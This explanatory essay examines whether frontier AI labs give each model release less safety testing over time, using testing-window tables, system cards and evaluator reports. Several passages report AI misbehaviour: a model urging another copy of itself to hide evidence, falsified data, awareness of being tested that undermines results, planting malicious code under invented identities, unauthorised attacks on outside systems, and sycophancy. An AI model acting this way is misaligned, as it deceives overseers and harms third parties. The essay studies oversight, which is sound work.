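# Why scrutiny per release can fall as AI systems grow more consequential

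## What would it mean for scrutiny per release to fall?

Companies that build advanced AI models test each new model before releasing it to the public. They look for dangerous abilities, such as helping people make biological weapons or break into computer networks, and for signs that the model deceives people or works around its instructions. In April 2025, a person familiar with the testing of o3, which OpenAI was about to launch, told the Financial Times, "We had more thorough safety testing when [the technology] was less important" (reprinted in Windows Central).

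The remark is puzzling because a more capable model with more users can do more damage if something is wrong with it, which seems a reason to check it more thoroughly than the one before. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, disagreed that there was a problem and said the company had "a good balance of how fast we move and how thorough we are", as TechBriefly (2025) reported. Both people may have been right, since a company can employ more testers than ever and still give each launch less attention than it once did, or less than the launch now needs.

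### From the end of training to the launch

A release makes a new or changed AI model available to people outside the company that built it. The company's own staff often start using the model long before then, which is called internal deployment. Between training and release, the company tests the model, outsiders test it, and the company adds safeguards, decides to launch and publishes a report. In practice these steps overlap.

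A company's own staff usually start testing a model for dangerous abilities and behaviour while it is still being trained. The company reports the results of these pre-deployment evaluations in a system card, a document published with the model that describes its tests and risks. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 describes a release process of repeated evaluations followed by a decision on the model's "AI Safety Level", which determines how strict its safeguards must be.

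External evaluators are organisations outside an AI company that test its models, such as METR, a nonprofit, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. OpenAI's *Early access for safety testing* listed outside testing by red teams (people who attack the model), third-party organisations, and the American and British government institutes, in addition to the company's own testing. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it received the final version, a second version without the usual safeguards, and the model's raw chain of thought, which is the text a model writes as it works towards an answer. The extra access matters because a tester who sees only a refusal cannot tell whether the model could have done the dangerous task.

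The testing window is the number of days between an evaluator's first access to a model and the end of testing or the launch. METR's window for GPT-5, in August 2025, was four weeks.

Test results then help determine which safeguards are used. OpenAI's published frontier safety policy sets out which abilities call for which tests and safeguards. According to Fortune (2026), a "High" rating under that policy should lead to tighter security, barriers to misuse by the public, protection against deceptive behaviour by the model during heavy internal use, and help for other cybersecurity teams. Fortune also reported that some experts doubted OpenAI had properly put the protection for internal use in place. If they are right, including a step in the policy does not guarantee that it is carried out.

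People with authority inside the company weigh all this and decide whether to launch, and the company publishes the system card with the model. It can be hard to say where the checking of one release ends. For example, in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic judged the new model no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which it had already assessed as posing very low alignment risk (the risk that a model pursues aims its makers did not intend). This reasoning is sensible if the comparison holds, but it also means some of the checking behind Opus 5 was done earlier, for a different release.

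Outsiders have tended to test models late in this sequence. Apollo Research, itself an external evaluator, wrote in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that until recently outside tests often covered only the final version of a model, shortly before its public release. Some of the worst risks can arise earlier. For instance, a misaligned model in internal use might tamper with the training of its successor, and a test in the last week before launch would come too late to prevent that.

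### What scrutiny consists of

Scrutiny per release is the checking that one release gets, as distinct from all the checking a company does in a year. It consists of the time, people, and computing power devoted to the checking, and the checkers' depth of access, independence, and power to stop the launch.

Testers can attempt less when they have less time. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) reviewed public evidence on outside testing in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. They concluded that evaluators with three weeks or less can run existing tests and find the obvious problems, but usually cannot design new tests, adapt old ones or repeat those that failed. GPT-4's testers had six months and found some of its worrying abilities only after two months, according to TechBriefly. More people can do some of this work in parallel, and more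 computing power lets them run each test many times, so the results depend less on chance.

Charnock and colleagues describe depth of access as ranging from black-box through grey-box to white-box. With black-box access, an evaluator sends the model questions and reads its answers, sometimes along with its chain of thought. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internal workings and the ability to train it further on the evaluator's own data. White-box access gives full access to the internal workings. They also count information about the model, such as what went into its training data and what the company's own tests found.

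Charnock and colleagues argue that time, access and information do not substitute for one another. A backdoor, meaning a hidden trigger that changes how the model behaves, can be very hard to find through questions alone, even for an evaluator who has the full training data. An evaluator with three days to read a thick file of internal reports will learn little from it. Greater access can still partly make up for a short evaluation period, because an evaluator who can see the probabilities that a model assigns to each possible next word needs fewer samples for a reliable estimate. If a company cuts the period from four weeks to one but starts sharing those probabilities, the net effect on scrutiny depends on which dangers the evaluator is looking for.

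Two pieces of METR's work at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 show that components of scrutiny can move in opposite directions. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* on a single internal document and called it "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication but removed nothing. About two weeks later, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up the company's own research, using much deeper access. METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for them, saying it could help other developers. The evaluators saw far more than in the first review, but readers had to take more of the argument on trust.

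Independence also has several parts. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) specifies that evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. In the same announcement, Anthropic gave a METR team "employee-like access", which makes its members embedded evaluators, meaning outsiders who work inside a company and see almost as much as its staff do. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, but it relies on companies for access to their models and for free use of them.

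Governments can also limit outside testing. The Trump administration had asked American developers not to share new models with the UK AI Security Institute before release, but reversed that decision in October 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). While the request stood, a developer that followed it lost one of its most experienced outside testers, even if it wanted the testing.

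The power to stop a launch is the component of scrutiny that outsiders most often lack. An external evaluator can warn the company and, if the contract allows, the public. With GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post, so even a public warning depended on the developer. A short test may protect people better than a long one if only the short test's result can postpone a launch.

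### Three versions of the claim

When someone complains that AI companies check their models less than they used to, they can mean that a company does less checking in a year, that scrutiny per release has fallen, or that scrutiny has fallen relative to what the system requires, even if the amount has grown. One of these can be true when another is false, so evidence for one is often not evidence for another.

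In an invented example, a company starts with 4 releases a year and 240 tester-weeks to spend on them (one tester-week is one person testing for one week). Later it has 20 releases a year and 600 tester-weeks. Its models have also become harder to test, so a thorough test of one release takes 90 tester-weeks instead of 40. Coverage is the number of tester-weeks each release gets divided by the number a thorough test needs. The last column shows the later company with 8 releases a year instead of 20.

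| Invented company | Earlier | Later, 20 releases | Later, 8 releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester-weeks a year | 240 | 600 | 600 |
| Releases a year | 4 | 20 | 8 |
| Tester-weeks per release | 60 | 30 | 75 |
| Tester-weeks for a thorough test | 40 | 90 | 90 |
| Coverage | 150% | 33% | 83% |

With 20 releases, total effort has risen 2.5 times, effort per release has halved, and coverage has dropped from 150% to 33%. The company could truthfully announce record spending on safety tests while a tester complained of having half as much time for each release. With 8 releases, each release gets more work than in the earlier period, but still less than a thorough test requires.

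Coverage is *E* / (*n* × *R*), where *E* is the yearly effort, *n* is the number of releases and *R* is the effort that a thorough test requires. Here *E* grew 2.5 times, while *n* grew 5 times and *R* grew 2.25 times, so *n* × *R* grew 11.25 times. The company would need 1,800 tester-weeks to test all 20 releases thoroughly, three times what it has.

The example's average of 30 tester-weeks could hide one major model with 220 and nineteen small updates with 20 each, and 20 might be plenty for some of those updates. Counting releases also takes judgement, since a company can change what a system can do without training a new model. Britain's AI Security Institute has suggested fresh tests after changes such as a new web-search tool or the ability to take in longer texts. Tester-weeks leave out the work done by software, which can let one person do what would once have taken a team. METR's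 *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes how an automated review of GPT-5's reasoning helped METR establish that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose.

Some scrutiny also isn't tied to a release. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave the evaluator their most capable internal models and private information about how they used and monitored AI. METR assessed whole companies and plans to repeat the exercise periodically, regardless of when models launch. None of the four had the right to approve the final report, though each could have quietly left the pilot before it ended. METR's *Updates* also list two three-week attempts to defeat the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their internal agents. Such work raises total scrutiny and may catch dangers that no pre-launch test would find, but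 it doesn't lengthen the next model's testing window.

*R* is the hardest quantity to estimate. Nobody publishes the number of tester-weeks that a thorough test of a given model requires, and evaluators would disagree about it. Still, there is good reason to think it has been growing. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported from METR's tests of public models that abilities relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure. Apollo Research has pointed to evaluation awareness, a model's capacity to tell a test from real use and adjust its behaviour. A deceptive model with that capacity could look harmless in every test, so a clean result now supports a weaker conclusion than it did when models could not recognise tests. An evaluator needs deeper access or more work to reach the same level of confidence as before.

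### Stakes, and why checking may not keep up with them

The stakes of a release are the harm a serious flaw could cause, given what the system can do, how many people use it and how much depends on it. A tendency to delete files without asking is a nuisance in a program that a few hundred hobbyists are trying out, but it could lead to deaths in an agent that manages a hospital's servers.

A release needs more scrutiny when the model is harder to test, because reaching a given level of confidence takes more work, and when the stakes are higher, because a higher level of confidence is worth reaching. Suppose the harm from a certain flaw grows tenfold while the chance that a model has the flaw stays the same. A company that tests as well as it did last year then exposes the public to ten times the expected harm. To keep the expected harm constant, it must cut the chance that its tests miss the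 flaw to a tenth.

Developers accept the general principle. OpenAI wrote in 2026 that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable, and that its standards must stay ahead of those risks. A company can do this by adding testers faster than it adds releases, or by releasing less often. But three mechanisms can reduce scrutiny per release.

When a company releases models often, it spreads its testing effort over more launches and is more likely to treat many of them as small changes to an approved product that seem to need only a light review. After a long run of launches without an accident, earlier warnings look like false alarms, and managers come to see the checks as an expense with no visible return. Once customers and investors are counting on the next model, each extra week of testing also costs the company money.

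## Do AI companies check each release less than they used to?

Since 2024, outside testers of the most advanced models have usually had between three days and four weeks before a launch. GPT-4, which OpenAI launched in March 2023, had about six months of testing. Judged on time alone, the tester's complaint about o3 was reasonable. But some testers now have more access than most earlier evaluators had, including to a model's private reasoning and its developer's records of misbehaviour inside the company.

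### The Financial Times report of April 2025

The complaint about o3 came from a Financial Times article published on 11 April 2025. According to Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), the newspaper cited eight people familiar with the matter. They said OpenAI had recently given its staff and outside groups just days to evaluate models, and was spending less time and fewer resources on reducing the risks they found. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* quoted a current tester as saying, "This is when we should be more cautious, not less". Some OpenAI researchers also thought the company no longer tested rigorously whether its models could help with biological weapons.

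Staff complained as well as outsiders, and the eight people described cuts to both internal and outside tests. Complaints from outsiders alone would be weaker evidence of reduced testing, because a company could shorten the outside tests while lengthening its own.

OpenAI replied that it still put safety first and pointed to automated tools and to tests of "near final" models. Automation answers part of the complaint. A program can put thousands of known questions to a model overnight, so a company that once needed weeks for this can finish in a day without losing anything. Automation helps less when a new model needs tests that nobody has written yet. Charnock and colleagues found that evaluators drop the work of developing new tests when they have three weeks or less.

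Testing a "near final" model raises a different problem, because the company may keep changing the model after the testers finish. Such testing is common. METR tested an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5 (a version saved during training), and the UK AI Security Institute tested an early snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The results still apply if the later changes are small, but outsiders usually have to trust the developer about that. In April 2026, OpenAI said it had dealt with a problem in GPT-5.5's protections against cyberattacks, and that its own external red-teaming had confirmed this. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reported that the UK institute could not run the tests needed to verify the final configuration.

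A longer evaluation window can make this problem worse. Charnock and colleagues point out that a model may change a good deal in the 20 working days before release, so the version evaluators receive at the start may differ too much from the one the public gets. A company that wants outsiders to spend a month on the exact version it launches has to finish the model and then wait a month to release it.

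### Testing windows from GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra

Most of the figures below for launches up to April 2026 come from miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, which collects statements from system cards and METR's reports. An AI model drafted the compilation. miclchen spot-checked and corrected it, and advises anyone who needs verified figures to check the originals. Other sources support two of the rows. METR's report on GPT-5 gives four weeks between first access and release, and Charnock and colleagues give less than a week for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The figure for Claude Sonnet 4 also comes from Charnock and colleagues.

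The figures for September 2026 come from Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos 5.1, press coverage of that launch, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Mythos 5.1 is the same model as Claude Fable 5.1, with looser restrictions for vetted users. CAISI is the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and SecureBio is a nonprofit that studies biological risks.

| Launch | Model | Outside tester | Reported window |
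|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | Individual experts | About six months |
| February 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Several groups | "A number of weeks" |
| May 2024 | GPT-4o | Red teamers | About 2.5 months before launch (inferred) |
| September 2024 | o1-mini | METR | 12 days |
| September 2024 | o1-preview | METR | 6 days |
| February 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | METR | About 1 week |
| February 2025 | GPT-4.5 | METR | 7 days |
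| April 2025 | o3 and o4-mini | METR | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) |
| May 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 | External evaluators | 1 week |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | METR | Three weeks of work, four weeks from access to launch |
| September 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | UK institute, Apollo Research | Less than a week |
| November 2025 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | METR | 2 weeks |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | UK institute | 8 days |
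| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | CAISI | 1 week |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | UK institute | 3 working days |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | CAISI | 1 week |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | SecureBio | 8 days |
| September 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.1 | METR | 10 working days |
| September 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.1 | UK institute | None before launch |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Apollo Research | 3 days |

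The six months of testing for GPT-4 and the six days for o1-preview measure different things. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts for GPT-4 in August 2022, about seven months before the launch, and never stated how long each of them had access. GPT-4o's red teamers likewise worked on snapshots from different stages of training. The six days were the time one organisation, METR, had with one late version of o1-preview, and OpenAI's own staff may have tested that model for much longer. Some of the apparent decline therefore comes from comparing a whole testing programme with one organisation's access. The Financial Times' sources are better evidence of a real decline, because they included people who worked on the testing and thought it had become less thorough.

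A fairer comparison follows one evaluator over time, though the trend depends on which evaluator is chosen. METR's testing windows have grown since 2024 but remain short. At OpenAI, it had six days with o1-preview, seven with GPT-4.5, two or three weeks with o3, three weeks with GPT-5 and two with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. At Anthropic, it went from about a week with Claude 3.7 Sonnet to ten working days with Mythos 5.1. The UK institute's windows at Anthropic have shrunk. It received Claude Sonnet 4.5 seven days before launch, then had eight days with Opus 4.5, three working days with Opus 4.6, and no access to Mythos 5.1 before its release.

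Nearly all of these windows fall short of the published standards. The European Union's July 2025 General-Purpose AI Code of Practice treats at least 20 working days as appropriate for most serious risks and most testing methods. AEF-1, a standard for outside evaluations, gives the same figure for substantially new systems. GPT-5 comes closest. METR first got access four weeks, or 20 working days, before the launch, though it did its work in three weeks. Every later window in the table is 10 working days or fewer. METR also did not assess GPT-5's alignment, or risks from misuse and persuasion.

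The table also has a selection problem. miclchen could include only models with a published test duration, and many others went through outside tests of unknown length. METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol, for instance, lists the access METR received in some detail but gives no dates. The record could look worse than normal practice if evaluators mention a test's length mainly when it was too short, or better if the companies that allow the least time are also the least likely to publish it.

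Even a testing period of published length may involve less testing than that length suggests. CAISI had Opus 4.5 for a week and spent at least two or three days red-teaming it, but nobody has published how it used the rest of the time.

### Complaints and missing tests in 2026

In July 2026, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that testers were complaining again. Some said they were getting far less time than before, in some cases days instead of weeks. Several evaluators often had to share one connection to the model and hit its usage cap before they could run large tests, so a week of access may allow much less than a week of testing.

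Money was also a constraint. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, said a client had asked for a harder version of a popular cybersecurity test, in which models must find and exploit serious unpublished flaws. To build it responsibly, he would have to buy information about these flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, said most of these problems arise because companies grant access voluntarily, so testers "have to stay on their good side".

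Axios gave no figures for the lost time and did not name the testers who reported it. Two system cards from early September allow a partial check, with mixed results. METR had ten working days with Mythos 5.1, more than it had with most earlier models. But Apollo Research had three days with GPT-6 Astra, and could read the model's reasoning on only two of them. Astra was the first model OpenAI rated "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level in its frontier safety policy. The rating means that the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

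In one of Apollo's simulated research tasks, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 36 of 100. Apollo also found mentions of being tested in Astra's reasoning in 41% of samples at one setting and 51% at a higher one. Given that awareness and the limited time for testing, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way. Apollo had gone further in February, when it declined to give any formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6.

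In the same week, Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without letting the UK institute test it first. TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* said, citing the Financial Times, that this had not happened before with a major model. Anthropic gave no reason. OpenAI launched Astra two days later and did let the institute test it first. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) described a fear in Britain that only Washington would review advanced models in future.

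The timing made the omission more serious. Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, noted that the institute had reported unauthorised actions by the previous model, Mythos 5, only weeks earlier. In cybersecurity tests with internet access and without the developer's safeguards, the institute recorded 19 such actions in 10 of 122 runs, and Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of the actions. In one case, an agent tried to plant malicious code in a real software project and invented identities to persuade the project's maintainer to accept it. The institute could still test Mythos 5.1 after the launch, but too late for Anthropic to fix any problems before customers used the model.

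### What testers can now see

The best evidence against a general decline is the access METR had to GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI gave METR the model's raw reasoning, a version without the usual safeguards, a guide to running the model in Codex, the company's coding software, and updated answers to a questionnaire about risk. OpenAI also described incidents from the model's use inside the company, including some in which GPT-5.6 Sol had tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

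An evaluator who only questions a model before launch would probably never learn of such incidents. METR found them reassuring in one respect, because if OpenAI's monitoring caught this behaviour, it would probably also catch something worse, such as a systematic attempt to gain power. METR acknowledged that this inference depends on the model being bad at hiding, and said it could become more worried if future models showed far fewer bad tendencies, because they might have learned to evade detection. It added that a traditional test before release cannot settle the question, since an evaluator would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

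METR reported that OpenAI's review led to no changes in its conclusions or tone, and it understood that the company was checking only for confidential material. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that rested on private information, so METR warned readers not to treat the exercise as "robust formal oversight". More access also did not make every measurement reliable. METR's estimates of how long a task GPT-5.6 Sol could complete ranged from 11 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR counted the model's cheating.

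METR's work on Mythos 5.1 relied even more on information from the developer, Anthropic. METR received scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire, an interview with a staff member who tracks AI's contribution to research, and another source it could not disclose. It ran only a few tests itself, on three sets of tasks, to complement this information. It concluded that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate advanced AI research projects lasting several weeks. Anthropic's information let METR consider much more evidence, since no outsider could have produced 212 benchmark scores in ten working days, but it also meant that errors in Anthropic's testing could carry over into the independent assessment.

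Companies give evaluators different levels of access. METR could see GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning but Apollo could not, so Apollo had to compare Astra's awareness of being tested with that of the older GPT-5.5. OpenAI gave four private red-teaming firms a form of grey-box access to Astra, which showed them the stage at which the safeguards had blocked an attack. SecureBio received a version without the biological safeguards.

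A company can also withdraw access. According to Ticong, Anthropic said in September 2025 that it had given government researchers access to its systems at several stages of development, along with unpublished configurations and security information. A year later, the UK institute could not test Mythos 5.1 before launch.

Limited tests still find serious problems. The UK institute built a new test for Astra after other models had attacked real software projects. It gave Astra hard cybersecurity tasks in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra took malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled out using it. The institute could not tell how much Astra's suspicion that the setting was fake had affected its behavior, and was still running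 follow-up experiments when OpenAI published the card.

### Long, late and missing system cards

Anthropic's system cards are very long, although system cards ought to be getting shorter if companies were simply cutting back on safety work. The contents list for the Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 card runs to page 210, and *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 The System Card*, a review on the forum LessWrong, gives the length of the previous pair's card as 319 pages. OpenAI publishes the Astra card as a web page without page numbers, but it has at least 78 figures, including those in its appendices. By contrast, Google's first card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, in April 2025, had six pages.

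A card's length is a poor measure of how much checking was done, though. About 40 pages of the Mythos 5.1 card report how well the model performs on benchmarks, and another 27 concern the model's welfare. METR's findings take up about two pages. Anthropic says it ran most of the evaluations itself. People may also not read all of a long card. The LessWrong reviewer admitted to skipping parts of the 319 pages.

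Outsiders often cannot check the claims that companies do publish. In its *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the Centre for AI Security and Safety at Simula, a Norwegian research institute, compared that card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. The centre reported that several of the strongest benchmark results depended on private test methods or on settings that customers cannot use. It also thought Anthropic had buried bad news by placing a reassuring headline above the UK institute's finding that Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks. The centre saw similar problems at all three companies, but credited Anthropic with disclosing more than the others about how its models compare with competitors' and about test answers leaking into training data.

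AI companies have released some models without a safety report (usually called a model card or system card), or published the report only later. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its six-page card about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April without a card, on the grounds that it was not a frontier model. xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025 and published a card the following month. When OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro, the accompanying card covered only GPT-5.4 Thinking. Without a card, outsiders cannot tell whether the company ran the safety tests.

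A card can also change after the launch. OpenAI published Astra's card on 3 September 2026 and revised it three times that month. Six days after the launch, it expanded its explanation of what its alignment tests could not show, including that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability. Later it corrected scores on a health benchmark and added appendices for two cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Correcting a card is better than leaving errors in it, but people who decided in the first week whether to rely on Astra had a less cautious version.

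The average company's score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, the best-known scored index of disclosure, fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. The researchers, from Stanford and other universities, changed some of the questions in between, so the two averages are not strictly comparable. The index also covers matters such as training data and computing power that have little to do with tests before a release. It supports the view that companies became more secretive, which makes a decline in checking harder to detect, but it provides little evidence about whether checking declined.

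### A verdict for each component

Outside testers have less time than GPT-4's testers had, although the published figures make the drop look larger than it is. Since 2024, METR has had longer testing windows, while the UK institute has had shorter ones at Anthropic. Apart from what the eight people told the Financial Times about OpenAI in 2025, there is too little public information about the companies' internal testing to say whether their own staff also have less time.

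Companies do not publish how many people check each release, so it is unknown whether that number has risen or fallen. The few figures available suggest that some major launches get large teams. For example, more than 70 experts at Microsoft spent several weeks testing GPT-5 by attacking it, though Microsoft is OpenAI's largest investor and therefore not an independent tester.

The computing power used to check each release has probably increased, at least inside the companies. OpenAI estimated that one part of its automated search for ways around Astra's safeguards used the equivalent of 200,000 hours, or about 23 years, on a single A100, a widely used AI chip. OpenAI also replayed more than 54,000 of its employees' past coding tasks with Astra to see how often the model would misbehave. It published no comparable total for GPT-4, so the size of the increase is uncertain. The outside testers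 who spoke to Axios were sharing a capped connection.

The evaluators that companies trust most now get deeper access than they used to, and METR's work on GPT-5.6 Sol is the clearest example. The improvement is uneven, since Apollo could not see the same model's reasoning.

Evaluators' access has grown faster than their independence. Those with the most access depend on the developer for information and sometimes need its permission to publish. A company can also exclude a government tester without giving a reason.

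None of the outside evaluators in these cases had the power to stop a launch. Anthropic wrote that input from external testers contributes to its launch decisions, and OpenAI's leadership decided, on the advice of an internal safety group, that Astra's safeguards were sufficient. After OpenAI's models broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during testing in July 2026, OpenAI itself introduced alignment tests that a model must pass before employees can use it widely, and it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet the new rules.

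## Why does each release get less checking when releases come more often?

Anthropic launched new models on four dates in 2024 and on nine between January and 1 September 2026, more than three times the rate. Unless its testing capacity grew as quickly, less of it was available for each launch.

### How often companies release models

In the count below, a launch is any date on which Anthropic made a new model available to people outside the company. Models launched on the same day count as one launch, because a company often tests them together. Models offered only to selected customers count, but new features and price changes do not. The dates up to June 2026 come from a table of 27 Claude models in *Anthropic's large language models*, a page on the wiki systems-analysis.ru, and the later ones come from Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026).

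| Period | Anthropic launches | Average days since the previous launch |
|---|---|---|
| 2023, from 14 March | 5 | 63 |
| 2024 | 4 | 84 |
| 2025 | 6 | 66 |
| 2026, to 1 September | 9 | 31 |

Anthropic launched models less often in 2024 than in 2023, and most of the acceleration came in 2026. Five of that year's nine gaps between launches were shorter than four weeks, and three of those were shorter than two weeks. The company has since launched at least two more models, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2, according to its *Newsroom* and its product page for Fable 5.2.

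For OpenAI, this count includes only the main models, because the company also releases many smaller versions. It launched GPT-4 in March 2023, GPT-4 Turbo that November and GPT-4o in May 2024, about seven months apart. From GPT-4o to GPT-5 in August 2025, the average gap was nearly four months. The AI Track's *OpenAI Releases GPT-5.5 as It Pushes Toward an AI Super App* lists further launches in November and December 2025 and in March and April 2026. OpenAI then previewed GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and launched GPT-6 Astra in September, which brought the average gap since GPT-5 down to about two months. Cheaper models followed Astra within weeks, including GPT-6.1 Sol on 29 September and, according to OpenAI's release notes (2026), GPT-6.1 Terra on 26 October.

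Google has started to release models in smaller steps. Gemini 3.1 Pro, in February 2026, was its first ".1" version (Constellation Research, *Google launches Gemini 3.1 Pro*, 2026). Five months later, Google was already offering Gemini 3.6 Flash, part of its faster and cheaper line (Tech Dev Notes, *Gemini Docs*, 2026).

### When a test takes longer than the gap between launches

Suppose one team needs four weeks to test a model, and the company launches a model every three weeks. In 12 weeks the company launches four models and the team tests three. The company can launch less often, hire a second team, cut each test to three weeks, or launch about one model in four without a full test.

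Adding a second team solves the staffing shortage, but that team has to start on the next model before the first team has finished with the previous one. What the first team learns about which tests work or which flaws to look for comes too late to guide the start of the second team's work. The developer also has less time to fix a flaw before training the next model.

Outside evaluators face a faster schedule than any one company, because they test models from several. Between January and 3 September 2026, Anthropic's launches and OpenAI's headline models totaled 13, or one every 19 days on average. But OpenAI released GPT-5.5 only a week after Claude Opus 4.7, and Astra two days after Claude Mythos 5.1. An evaluator that wanted four weeks with each model would have needed at least two full teams for these two companies alone.

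Nobody publishes how many qualified evaluators there are or how much computing power they have, so the evidence that both have grown more slowly than the number of releases is indirect. Axios reported that larger tests were using ever more computing power, at a time when outside testers were already sharing capped connections. People who read the results are also short of time. System cards had become so frequent that *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review of that pair's card on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, concentrated on what had changed.

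Frequent launches do not always mean hurried tests. OpenAI said in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it had spent "multiple weeks" looking for weaknesses in that model's safeguards. A company can start testing one model while still launching another if it has enough people and computing power for both.

### Updates that each look small

A company can also save effort by testing minor updates less than major ones. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, described this practice in *Frontier Capability Assessments*. When early measurements suggest that a model is only slightly better than its predecessor, developers may run mostly automated tests and compare the scores with those of a model they have already assessed, which takes days. If a model may be close to a dangerous level of ability, they test for the specific skills that an attacker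 would need, which can take up to a couple of weeks, or longer if the results are worrying.

The reasoning is sound for any single update. If a new model is no better at biology than one that has been in use for a year without adding much risk, a month of biological testing would probably be wasted. The Forum also argues that developers who improve their models in small, planned steps get fewer surprises.

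The trouble comes when each update is compared only with the one before. Suppose a company does full tests only when a model scores at least 20% higher than its predecessor on some measure of dangerous ability. It then releases five updates, each 15% better than the last. None of them reaches 20%, but together they multiply the original score by 1.15 five times:

1.15 × 1.15 × 1.15 × 1.15 × 1.15 = 2.01

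The measure has doubled without a full test. If the company had instead compared each update with the last fully tested model, the second update would have triggered a full test, because the score would have risen by 32%.

Steps of about this size do occur. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 68.3% on a SecureBio test of advanced bioengineering knowledge, up from 59.7% for GPT-5.5, a relative increase of 14% from one version number to the next. SecureBio and METR both examined GPT-5.6 Sol, so OpenAI did not skip outside testing for this release. A knowledge test also doesn't measure danger directly. Its scores cannot go above 100%, and a model that answers 14% more questions correctly may be much more useful to an attacker, or hardly more useful at all.

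Comparisons can also pass on old mistakes. If Anthropic's assessment of Claude Fable 5 missed a flaw that Claude Opus 5 shares, comparing the two would make Opus 5 look safe too.

### OpenAI's flattering update to GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o and withdrew the update days later because the model had become sycophantic, trying to please users at the expense of honesty. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's first post about the problem.

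OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since May 2024. For such an update, its staff often test many small training changes separately, combine them into one model, and evaluate the result. The April version combined changes meant to make better use of memory, newer data and user feedback. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. One of them rewarded the model during training for the kinds of answers that users marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

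OpenAI ran automated tests and safety tests on the combined model, had experienced staff talk to it, and tried it on a small number of users. The automated test results looked good, and the users liked the model. But none of the tests required for launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance on the model, but their work was not yet part of the launch process.

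Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had to choose between their impressions and the favourable numbers, and it launched the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

OpenAI reserved some of its heavier checks for other kinds of launch. It tested for severe risks, such as help with biological weapons, only when a model might be at the frontier, and it used red teams for frontier models and risky new products. It expected the April update to be fairly subtle and did not announce it in advance. Red teams might have noticed the flattery, although OpenAI's safety tests at the time focused on malicious users, and the flattery put ordinary users at risk. Spending longer on the same automated tests would not have helped, because they measured the wrong things. More time for hands-on testing might have helped if managers had given the testers' doubts more weight.

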